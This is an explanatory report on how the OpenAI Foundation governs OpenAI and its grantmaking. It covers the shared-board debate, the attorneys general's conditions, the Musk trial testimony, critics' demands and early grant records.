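# Who decides how the OpenAI Foundation spends: governance of grantmaking by nonprofits that own frontier AI companies

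## What the OpenAI Foundation is and what it controls

The OpenAI Foundation is a US charity that controls OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and owns about a quarter of it. Its stake was worth roughly $167 billion at the end of 2025, which makes the foundation the largest charity in the country, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation both oversees a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable AI models, and makes grants. For most of OpenAI's history, it had very little money for grants.

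### How one charity came to hold both control and money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation registered in Delaware. Its mission was and still is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to help it scale up research and deployment. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the management of the business. The nonprofit therefore had a claim on profits that could be enormous but might never arrive. Reuters reported in November 2023 that its stake in the business was about 2%.

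In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that a new for-profit corporation run its operations, while the nonprofit would hold shares in the corporation and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have become a rich but conventional foundation, with no more say over OpenAI's technology than any other minority shareholder.

State attorneys general supervise charities in the United States. Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and Rob Bonta of California, where it has its headquarters, both had authority over the plan. Jennings had already opened a review in October 2024. Both officials then pressed OpenAI to change the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and before the deal closed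 it said the nonprofit would also receive a stake worth more than $100 billion. The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the three arrangements. Four critics of the restructuring, including a former OpenAI employee, signed it. The table condenses part of its comparison.

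| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's | Appoints the company's directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's money | About 2% of the business, plus all profits above the cap | Roughly 9–19%, based on a reported $30 billion | 26%, or about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares |
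| Philanthropy | Little | Health care, education, science | Health and disease, protection against AI's risks |

The four signatories called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. They could not say whether the charity was better off financially, because OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the old profit caps or the full terms of the right to more shares.

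Both attorneys general attached conditions to the deal. California's are in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025 (California Department of Justice, 2025). Elizabeth Kim, a senior assistant attorney general, signed it for the state, and Renny Hwang, a deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's operating companies, signed for the nonprofit. Jennings issued Delaware's statement of no objection the next day, on largely the same terms. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the two agreements, covering matters such as who appoints the company's directors, who makes the final decisions on safety, and how often senior executives must be available to meet the California attorney general. The agreements contain almost nothing about grants. The California memorandum requires the foundation's board to see that the foundation carries out its charitable purpose, but it sets no amount,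 timetable or procedure for giving money away.

### Shares that carry control and shares that carry money

The company is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit business. Delaware law requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI Group's stated benefit is the same as the foundation's mission. But under the restructuring agreements, the company's directors may consider only that mission on questions of safety and security.

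The foundation controls this company mainly through a special class of stock, the Class N shares. While the foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval before it changes its stated mission, sells itself or its material assets, issues more Class N shares, or, with some exceptions, creates other stock that votes on directors. Only the foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares. It has to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to a charter amendment that would materially weaken the shares.

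The one gap in this control is that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain found this in the company's certificate of incorporation, which also bars shareholders other than the foundation from removing more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The foundation would still choose the replacements.

The foundation's wealth lies in a separate holding of ordinary shares, which rise and fall in value with other investors' shares. At closing, they made up 26% of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also has a warrant, a contractual right to receive additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. At the end of 2025, the foundation's shares were worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to shares were worth $26.8 billion,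 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

The foundation's ordinary shares and Class N shares are legally separate, so it could sell all its ordinary shares, spend the proceeds on grants, and still appoint the company's board. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) make this point as a warning to investors in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Both belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic organizations that has campaigned over the restructuring. The California memorandum supports their reading, since it ties the foundation's powers to the Class N shares and does not mention a minimum holding of ordinary shares.

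However, selling all its ordinary shares would somewhat weaken the foundation's control. If each ordinary share carries one vote and the foundation holds 26%, the other shareholders would need about nine-tenths of their own votes to reach the two-thirds required to remove a director the foundation supports. If the foundation held none, they would need only two-thirds. The foundation's power to appoint directors does not depend on its ordinary shares, but those shares help protect the directors it chooses from removal.

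### The two jobs and the duties attached to them

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is a public charity. US tax law divides charities into public charities and private foundations. Public charities typically qualify through broad public support or the kind of work they do, while private foundations usually get their money from one family or company. Unlike public charities, private foundations must pay out a minimum amount each year, and they face tighter limits on owning businesses.

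The foundation's directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act with loyalty and care on behalf of someone else. They owe these duties to the foundation, its mission and its public beneficiaries, whom the Delaware Department of Justice describes as "all of humanity". Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents those beneficiaries. A company's directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders, so a person who sits on both boards has two sets of duties. The California memorandum requires anyone in that position to take annual training on both sets, which the company's chief compliance officer and outside counsel provide together.

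The foundation oversees the company by choosing its directors and through the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which reviews how the company develops and releases models. The committee can order changes, and it can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow that release. Under the California memorandum, this authority rests on a contract between the foundation and the company, not on the Class N shares alone. The committee's chair must be a foundation director who does not sit on the company's board.

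Bret Taylor, who chairs the foundation's board, announced an initial pledge of $25 billion for grants on the day the restructuring closed. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) divided the money between health research and AI resilience, the foundation's term for work to reduce the risks of AI, but gave no date for spending it. The company must provide staff, research or access to AI models free of charge when the foundation reasonably requests them to support its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. This arrangement could let a grantmaker with few employees of its own rely heavily on the company.

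The endowment ties the foundation's grantmaking to its control of the company. Taylor presents this as a strength, because the foundation has more to give away when the company succeeds. But delaying a profitable model for safety reasons could also shrink the grant budget. Not For Private Gain raised a particular concern about the warrant, which pays out only if the share price multiplies within a fixed period. That condition might lead the foundation to favor speed when caution would be better for the public. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge how strong that incentive is without the warrant's full terms.

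### Whether any other AI developer has a charitable owner

As of December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appears to be the only nonprofit that owns or controls a frontier AI company. Aguilar and Bracy name Microsoft, Google and Anthropic as competitors that have no charitable shareholder in control of their boards. Charities with a longer record of giving away money from a business they control are in other industries.

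Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, comes closest. It too is a public benefit corporation, and an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of its directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped draft the trust's design as Anthropic's lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but this is a purpose trust, which its trustees manage to achieve a stated aim. Anthropic picked the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting the company. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, while the company's founders control the vote on the other three.

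The trust differs because its only known holding in the company is a single Class T share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, describes that class as having no economic rights. The share pays no dividends, and the trust could not use it to fund grants. Anthropic describes the trust's work as selecting directors and receiving notice of certain major corporate actions, and does not mention grants. Some uncertainty remains because the trust agreement was not public in early October 2026, as loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

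The trust also keeps its trustees off the company's board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four trustees and one vacant seat as of October 2026, and none of the four is among the directors loops names. Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company. The OpenAI Foundation's directors, by contrast, oversee a charity whose wealth is almost entirely OpenAI stock.

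Anthropic plans to give money away through a different body, a new Public Benefit Fund. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), it committed 5% of its shares to the fund, subject to stockholder approval, with a further 2% at the board's discretion for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so the ownership is the reverse of OpenAI's. Anthropic chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving. Both companies have shares called Class N, but the shares serve different purposes. Those Anthropic put into the fund carry no votes except where the law requires them, whereas OpenAI's exist to give their holder control.

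### The overlap between the two boards

Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors are also directors of the company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical scorecard published a year after the restructuring. OpenAI defends this deliberate overlap as a way to keep the mission and commercial success moving together and to avoid "fragmented governance".

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That is a little too strong, because the nonprofit's board fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in November 2023. But Altman returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors responsible left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown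 in trust rather than safety concerns, so the episode is weak evidence for or against the nonprofit's control.

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, thinks the final deal protects the charity better than the earlier proposals did. But she worries about the directors who serve on the boards of both the foundation and the company. She told Stokel-Walker that for them "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Those directors hold most of the votes on the foundation's board, which has final authority over its money. Some of that money is for research into the dangers of AI, including the kind their own company sells.

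## The case for one board over the charity and the company

OpenAI's leaders defend the overlap between the two boards as a strength. Bret Taylor has made most of the argument, in posts in October 2025 and March 2026 and in sworn testimony in May 2026 at a federal trial in Oakland, California. The trial was over a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had turned a charity into a business for their own benefit, but the jury sided with OpenAI.

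There are four arguments for having one board. First, the charity and the company have the same mission, so directors can serve both without working against either. Second, a charity does not really control its company unless it takes part in directing it. Third, directors who know the technology can see where money is needed to reduce its risks. Fourth, the charity has more to give away as the company grows. Taylor has publicly made the arguments about mission and growth. The arguments about control and knowledge rest on briefer statements by OpenAI and on what happened when the board fired Sam Altman in 2023.

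### One mission for two organizations

In October 2025 Taylor wrote that both the business and the foundation would advance OpenAI's mission. In March 2026, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, he described the foundation's tasks as helping people use AI on hard problems such as disease and preparing society for the challenges of more capable AI. Grants and control of the company then serve the same purpose, and a single board can weigh them against each other. If a planned model would make it easier to create a dangerous virus, the directors could delay the model, pay for better detection of outbreaks, or do both, while two separate boards would have to negotiate a response.

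The foundation and the company share a mission, and that mission has legal weight. The company's directors may consider only the mission in safety and security decisions, so a director who sits on both boards has to apply the same standard on each. When the foundation votes on a grant, that director has no right to favor the company's stockholders.

On business decisions, where stockholders' interests also count, OpenAI argues that commercial success serves the mission. Taylor testified that the company can attract a broad range of investment, which "significantly derisks our ability to achieve our mission" (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). This argument is partly a value judgment, because someone who thinks the race to build AGI is itself the main danger could accept every fact in Taylor's testimony and still regard the investment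 as a setback.

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff objected that the foundation is rich but "is not developing AGI", which he called the charity's original purpose. His objection supports keeping the charity and the company together, because a foundation with no part in running the company would only make grants, which would take it even further from that purpose. Under the current structure, OpenAI can reply that the charity develops AGI through a company it controls, but only if the charity really does control the company.

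### Why control might need shared directors

OpenAI says it wants to avoid "fragmented governance." The phrase is vague, but the events of November 2023 suggest what it could mean. A separate foundation board that disagreed with the company could block certain decisions or replace the company's directors, but these drastic steps could damage the business that provides the charity's wealth. Directors who sit on both boards can instead argue and vote before the company acts.

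The nonprofit's board used its formal power to fire Altman but could not keep him out. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the firing, testified that this "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, according to Luciano-Adams. Altman agreed to return on the condition that a new board replace the old one, and he wanted a board that was "stable" and "would work with me", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported from his testimony.

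The old board had also struggled to stay informed. Natasha McCauley, a director from 2018 to 2023, testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the organization's leaders keeping the board informed. She said in a deposition covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026) that she and her colleagues had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A seat on the company's board could give directors a fuller view of the business.

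This history supports a single board less than it first appears to. The nonprofit whose board fired Altman already controlled the business's management, and that did not solve the information problem. OpenAI also has a way to inform directors without giving them a vote at the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer, and OpenAI planned the same role for a second director. Taylor explained Kolter's position at trial by saying that the nonprofit's board needs the safety committee but the company's does not, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. If an observer's seat is enough for the chair of a committee that can halt a model's release, it is not obvious why directors need a company vote to approve research grants.

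It is reasonable to think that directors who serve on both boards can learn more and step in earlier, but how much independence the charity should give up for that is a value judgment.

### Directors who know the technology

The foundation's plans for AI resilience include independent testing of AI models, stronger industry standards, and basic research on preventing safety problems or catching them early. Choosing among these projects takes technical knowledge, some of which exists only inside the companies that build the models. A company director might learn that a safety method had failed on an unreleased model months before outside researchers could, and the foundation could then pay for work on that failure.

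Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) shows that the board has relevant experience. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, an oncologist who led the development of cancer drugs at Genentech, ran the Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020. Paul Nakasone led the National Security Agency. Adebayo Ogunlesi founded a large investment firm, and his knowledge of finance matters because the charity's endowment is a single holding that is hard to sell. Kolter runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

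But these people gained their expertise in careers outside OpenAI, so they could bring it to a separate board too. Two of the board's AI safety specialists, Kolter and Paul Christiano, are the only two directors without a vote at the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that rapid progress in AI could soon lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and that OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it "rises to the occasion". He joined to help the safety committee, and said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. His reasoning supports keeping the charity in control of the company, but it does not depend on the other nine directors sitting on both boards.

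A seat on the company's board can give a foundation director confidential knowledge. If that knowledge improves grantmaking, the foundation should sometimes fund work on problems that other funders have missed.

### The argument from shared growth

Taylor's most concrete argument is that OpenAI needed far more computing power than its donors could pay for. Altman testified that he and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, had raised about $50 million from charitable sources when the work required hundreds of millions and then billions. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion. When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pointed out that Stanford had raised $3 billion, Altman replied, "I do not believe I could get $200 billion into a nonprofit," according to The Mendocino Voice.

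That was roughly the value of the foundation's stake by May 2026, up from about $130 billion at the restructuring less than seven months earlier. Each $100 billion increase in the company's value raises the value of the foundation's ordinary shares by roughly $26 billion, as long as new shares do not dilute its holding.

The restructuring also changed when the charity could use its wealth. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, said that under a 2023 agreement the business had to make $275 billion to pay the returns it had promised. Microsoft would get $92 billion of that, and the nonprofit $6.08 billion, or about 2.2%. The nonprofit would receive the remaining profits only after those payments, and investors' promised returns were due to rise by 20% a year from 2025. With ordinary shares, the foundation no longer has to wait behind other investors. Taylor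 called this "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". He later testified that being able to sell shares had let the foundation finance its work, including research on Alzheimer's disease (Lopatto, 2026).

Schizer said that in both the 2023 deal and the 2025 restructuring, the charity gave up significant value without properly assessing what it got in return. When one of OpenAI's lawyers asked him whether a lack of money had prevented OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission, he answered that OpenAI could have had more money if the board had done its job, according to The Mendocino Voice. Schizer could still be right despite the size of the endowment, because a charity can be very rich and still have received less than its fair share.

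The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) summed up OpenAI's view of the tight link between charity and company as "not a flaw but a feature". The company's growth is a reason for the foundation to own shares, but it does little to justify shared directors, because a foundation with the same shares and an entirely separate board would gain just as much.

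To connect growth with shared directors, OpenAI would have to show that sharing directors makes the company more successful. It might do so by reassuring investors, who after November 2023 might hesitate to fund a company if people with no responsibility for its results could replace its board. This is a plausible guess about investors, but it isn't evidence about grants. Whether a charity should stake so much on one company is a separate value judgment.

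### What legal experts told the court

Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI, examined the 100 largest US charities and found that 92% had for-profit subsidiaries, according to Local News Matters. He said it was not exceptional for a subsidiary to be larger than its parent, citing the trust that owns the Hershey candy company and runs a school for underprivileged children in Pennsylvania. In most of the cases he examined, the charity had less control over its subsidiary than OpenAI's nonprofit has.

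This is good evidence that a charity can properly own a large business and control it closely. It is weaker evidence for shared directors, because the 92% figure measures how many charities have subsidiaries, not who sits on their boards. A hospital that owns a small billing company also faces little of the temptation that comes with an endowment almost entirely in one company's stock.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the overlap, with conditions on who may sit on the boards, and their decision is the best legal support for it. According to Schizer's testimony, a nonprofit's directors may still dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, and they must still protect the charity's economic interests when it works with for-profit investors. John Coates, a Harvard law professor who testified for OpenAI, rejected Schizer's view that the nonprofit had received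 unfair deals and said that some of Schizer's opinions lacked quantitative analysis.

The trial did not settle the matter. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported, and the judge had limited questions about the 2025 restructuring because it happened after Musk filed the lawsuit.

A commentator in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026) asked of the shared directors, "how can the board oversee itself?" OpenAI has a partial answer, since a board's main job is to oversee executives, and in mid-2026 OpenAI classed every director except Altman as independent. When Molo asked Altman whether he could fire himself, he said, "I have no present intent of doing so," but the other directors could outvote him. Their independence from executives does not help when the interests of the charity and the company conflict, as they could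 over a grant for research that might hurt the company's sales, because mostly the same people are responsible for both.

### What should happen if OpenAI is right

Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The same test applies to the case for a shared board. If defenders of a shared board are right, the foundation's record should increasingly match the left-hand column of this table.

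| Expected result | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competent staff | Experienced grantmakers with real influence over what the board approves | Senior posts that stay empty or go mainly to company insiders |
| Grants that do not depend on OpenAI's products | Unrestricted money; recipients free to use rivals' models or none | Grants in the form of OpenAI credits, or with a requirement to use its tools |
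| Fast growth in giving | Payments that rise along with the value of the stake | Large pledges followed by small payments |
| Safety money that does not serve sales | Grants for tests that could delay or embarrass OpenAI | Grants mainly for work that makes its products easier to sell |

In 2026 the foundation hired an experienced outside grantmaker and an OpenAI co-founder to lead programs, but in June it still had no executive director.

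The nonprofit made $7.5 million in grants in 2024, according to a Bloomberg figure that The Chronicle of Philanthropy cites, and about $41 million in 2025, according to EconoTimes. In March 2026 Taylor said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. That minimum would be about 24 times the 2025 total but only 0.6% of the value of the foundation's stake in the company at the end of 2025.

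Early grants offer some evidence that the foundation's giving is independent of OpenAI's products. In December 2025 the foundation announced $40.5 million in unrestricted grants to more than 200 nonprofits. One recipient, PICO California, belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of critics. Its director told the Chronicle that the $450,000 grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the standard ones for charities. The foundation's program to help nonprofits adopt AI is a harder test of that independence. Inside Philanthropy describes the program as focused more on spreading AI tools and training than on writing checks. If most of those tools are OpenAI's, the program will be hard to distinguish from marketing.

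Safety grants are the hardest to judge because the same research can protect the public and help sales. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests, for instance, is also more attractive to business customers. Grants for independent testing, which the foundation plans to make, are easier to judge because outsiders will be able to see whether the testers it pays publish results that are bad for OpenAI.

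## The case for a separately governed foundation

Critics of the shared board doubt that directors of OpenAI's business will pay for tests that could embarrass it, so they want people with no role in the company to control the grant money. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), the coalition that has led this campaign, wants the charity's assets "under the control of an independent charitable entity". Its best-known members include Orson Aguilar of the advocacy group LatinoProsperity, Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity, and Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, one of the country's largest community foundations. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker focused on low-income workers, has made similar criticisms.

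Advocates of a separately governed foundation start from the premise that the charity's assets belong to the public. They argue that directors who are also responsible for the company's value will avoid grants that threaten it, leaving only grants that improve the company's image.

### Who owns the money, and who should spend it

In NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), Bell said that OpenAI had built up its assets "for the explicit, charitable purpose of benefiting humanity". OpenAI's articles of incorporation support this, describing its assets as "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". A California deputy attorney general cited that wording in a letter to OpenAI in December 2024.

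In April 2025, more than 50 labor and nonprofit groups petitioned Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Fred Blackwell, the San Francisco Foundation's chief executive, said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that his foundation did not oppose every conversion of a nonprofit into a business. He wanted a proper accounting of the assets and "an independent entity that comes out the other end". The coalition modeled its proposal on the 1990s conversions of California's nonprofit health insurers, which left their wealth with separate foundations.

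Public Citizen went further in *As OpenAI Goes For-Profit, ‘Conflicted and Compromised’ OpenAI Nonprofit Cannot Be Allowed*, urging the attorneys general to make OpenAI pay a new charity with no ties to the company. It called the existing nonprofit a "rubber stamp" and wanted it dissolved.

OpenAI accepts that the assets are charitable, and its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argues that the nonprofit's control of the company will keep charitable funding "prioritized, sustained, and commensurate with the PBC's revenues and profits". The two sides therefore disagree mainly about who will spend the money well. The critics cannot settle that question by arguing that the assets belong to the public, because the directors of every charity spend money that is not their own, so they must also show that these directors are likely to choose badly.

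### How a shared board could skew the grants

Suppose a research group asks the foundation for $20 million to test whether OpenAI's next model gives dangerous advice to teenagers. A bad result could delay the model, reduce sales and help competitors. A director who sits on both boards may have just heard the company's release plans, and could sincerely conclude that the study is poorly designed or that the company's own tests are good enough. Many other applicants have worthwhile projects, so the board can reject this one without giving a special reason, and the public may never hear about it.

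Bell told CalMatters that the arrangement had "a bazillion conflicts of interest" (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*). The conflicts especially worried her because the foundation needs to watch for harm to children, workers and the economy. Aguilar objected that the nonprofit still operates under the influence of the business it is supposed to oversee.

The directors' duty of loyalty to the charity should counter this bias, but it is easier to enforce against a director who takes the charity's money than against one who prefers a cancer project to a study of chatbots. Both grants would serve the mission, and an outsider would struggle to prove why the board chose one over the other.

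Separate directors would remove only part of the pressure. Based on the value of the foundation's ordinary shares at the end of 2025, a 1% fall in OpenAI's share price would cost the foundation about $1.4 billion, more than the $1 billion minimum it expected to invest in the year from March 2026. Even directors with no connection to the company might hesitate to fund work that could set off such a fall. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the coalition wants the foundation to diversify because an AI bubble might burst. Owning other assets would also reduce the foundation's potential losses from funding OpenAI's critics.

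Bracy said the foundation is "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" whether it spends $50 million or $50 billion. Howard called the first $40.5 million in grants "an embarrassingly small amount of money" for an organization with OpenAI's resources. It was OpenAI's largest outside philanthropic commitment at the time, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), but it came to about 0.03% of the foundation's stake. Larger grants would address Howard's objection but not Bracy's, which the foundation could meet only by paying for things that a company's public relations department would refuse to fund.

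Bracy's description gives little information about how much good the grants do. Some of the first grants paid for mental health support for veterans, which helps them whatever the donor's motives. The critics' case is strongest for grants where the public's interests differ from the company's.

### What OpenAI's own commission advised

Some of the critics' concerns also appear in advice OpenAI asked for. In April 2025 it convened a commission on the future of its nonprofit. The five members who signed its report included the labor organizer Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who had led the California Endowment, one of the foundations created from the insurers' wealth. Over three months they heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations.

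In its July report, the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) wrote that the nonprofit should have "insulation from for-profit interference" and put "humanity over velocity or valuation". It said the nonprofit's directors should owe their highest loyalty to the public mission and follow stricter conflict-of-interest rules than the company's. The commission also wanted a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets and guaranteed funding from the company.

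The commission asked for loyalty, rules and money that would protect the nonprofit's independence, but left open whether the same people could serve on both boards. Its advice therefore supports the critics' concern about commercial influence more than their call for separate directors. The advice is still useful evidence, because OpenAI chose the commissioners and they praised its researchers' commitment to the mission, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger.

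The commission went further in giving communities a say. It proposed regional hubs where local institutions would help set funding priorities, public records of how outside advice changed the nonprofit's decisions, and formal ways to dissent. It also recommended term limits for grantmaking staff and wanted the nonprofit's staff and leaders to include people from affected communities.

Newsday reported that the commission's advice was not binding. OpenAI's board thanked the commission for "valuable input" and promised to keep listening, but did not commit to any of its governance proposals. The commission then disbanded. Ross later told the Chronicle that inside the company "there's this epic struggle between mission and profit".

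### What the critics have asked for and received

When the restructuring closed in October 2025, the coalition praised Bonta for taking its concerns seriously but said two remained. Bell had asked for a "fair and independent valuation" and independent governance of the assets, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*.

EyesOnOpenAI repeated both requests in a letter to Bonta in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The coalition asked for a third-party valuation before the company sold shares to the public and a review of whether the foundation's governance protected it from conflicts of interest. It argued that trial evidence showed OpenAI's leaders judging the structure by what they stood to gain. It also cited text messages between Sam Altman and two Microsoft executives as a reason to ask whether Microsoft had hand-picked the board. OpenAI had told Bonta a year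 earlier that Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board and had never controlled OpenAI. The messages are a reason to investigate but do not establish who chose the directors.

Of the critics' main requests, listed in the table, a required payout is the least formal. Howard and others objected that the foundation has no duty to distribute its wealth, but the coalition's summary of its May letter does not mention a payout.

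| Request | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Separate directors | Partly met. Two of the eleven directors have no vote at the company |
| Independent valuation | Not met by July 2026, according to Aguilar and Bracy |
| Diversified assets | Not met at the end of 2025, when OpenAI shares and share rights made up almost all of the foundation's wealth |
| Required payout | Not met. The foundation sets its own spending targets |
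| Community voice | Partly met. Commission members helped to choose the 2025 grants, but the commission itself no longer exists |

The foundation has been slow to appoint directors who serve only on its own board. The California memorandum gave it a year to add one such director, and it appointed Paul Christiano in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The coalition's *OpenAI Report Card* called this the "bare minimum". Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined in July, and they sit on both the foundation's and the company's boards.

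Christiano's appointment shows that OpenAI will accept a director who criticizes it. On the day of the announcement, Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. But on a disputed grant, Christiano and Zico Kolter could not outvote the nine directors who serve on both boards.

### Subpoenas for some critics, a grant for another

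Neither side can easily explain how OpenAI treated its critics in 2025. During the litigation with Musk, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* named six of them, including the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute and Encode, an AI safety group.

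*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Encode and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, each received a subpoena in early August. In an account that appears in thezvi's post *OpenAI #15*, Calvin describes a sheriff's deputy arriving at dinnertime. OpenAI wanted all of Calvin's private communications about SB 53, a California bill that created transparency rules and whistleblower protections at large AI companies. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, another nonprofit critical of OpenAI, said the company had demanded all of the group's communications with journalists, among others.

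Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had taken Musk's side early in the case and that the subpoenas were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. According to The Decoder, he also said that using a sheriff to deliver them was standard. Calvin replied that Musk had no involvement with Encode. OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask whether Musk was paying its critics, since he was suing it and owned a competing company. But it did not need every message about a state bill to find out. The breadth of the demands is the best evidence that they served to intimidate, though it does not prove OpenAI intended this.

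During the dispute, the foundation invited nonprofits to apply to its People-First AI Fund from 8 September to 8 October 2025. According to OpenAI, nearly 3,000 organizations applied and 208 received unrestricted grants. PICO California, a faith-based organizing network that belongs to the coalition, received $450,000, more than twice the average grant of about $195,000. Its director said PICO would stay in the coalition and keep pressing the foundation to give more.

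The subpoenas show that criticizing OpenAI can burden a small nonprofit, which may have to hire lawyers, search years of messages and explain to its donors why a court case mentions it. They do not show that the foundation punishes critics who apply for grants. Separate directors at the foundation probably would not have prevented the subpoenas, because the company would still have been fighting Musk in court. But applicants would have known that the people deciding on their grants had no stake in the lawsuit.

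PICO's grant shows that a coalition member could receive funding and continue to criticize the foundation. It is weaker evidence about critics who never applied, or who softened their criticism in the hope of a grant. The selection process may also have helped PICO, because outside grant experts and commission members reviewed applications alongside the foundation's team. A large grant to one of the subpoenaed groups would be stronger evidence of tolerance, as would a second grant to PICO after another year of criticism, since grantees who want renewal have a reason to keep quiet.

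### What the critics' position predicts

If the critics are right, the foundation will spend little on work that could slow or embarrass the company. Good tests of their theory would be grants for safety evaluations that outsiders can publish without OpenAI's consent, campaigns for stricter AI laws, and investigations into harm to ChatGPT's users. The commission recommended several grants of this kind, including independent safety research and sustained funding for public-interest advocacy groups that might "contest" how companies deploy AI. Even billions of dollars for Alzheimer's research wouldn't test the theory, because few people at OpenAI would have a reason to object.

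Early evidence is mixed. In late 2025 OpenAI introduced a $2 million program for research on AI's harms, about a twentieth of what the foundation gave to community groups that year. Some observers called the program "grantwashing" and warned that small grants could compromise researchers' independence and leave the largest risks unstudied.

The OpenAI Foundation's *Committing to communities* (2026) gives the rules for the next $50 million, which favor community services, the arts and local journalism. The rules exclude university research centers and programs housed in think tanks, where some people study AI companies. That exclusion makes sense for a fund meant for small local groups, so it is weak evidence of bias. Applicants do not have to use OpenAI's products, and most of the grants are again unrestricted, so a nonprofit newsroom could spend its grant on investigating OpenAI.

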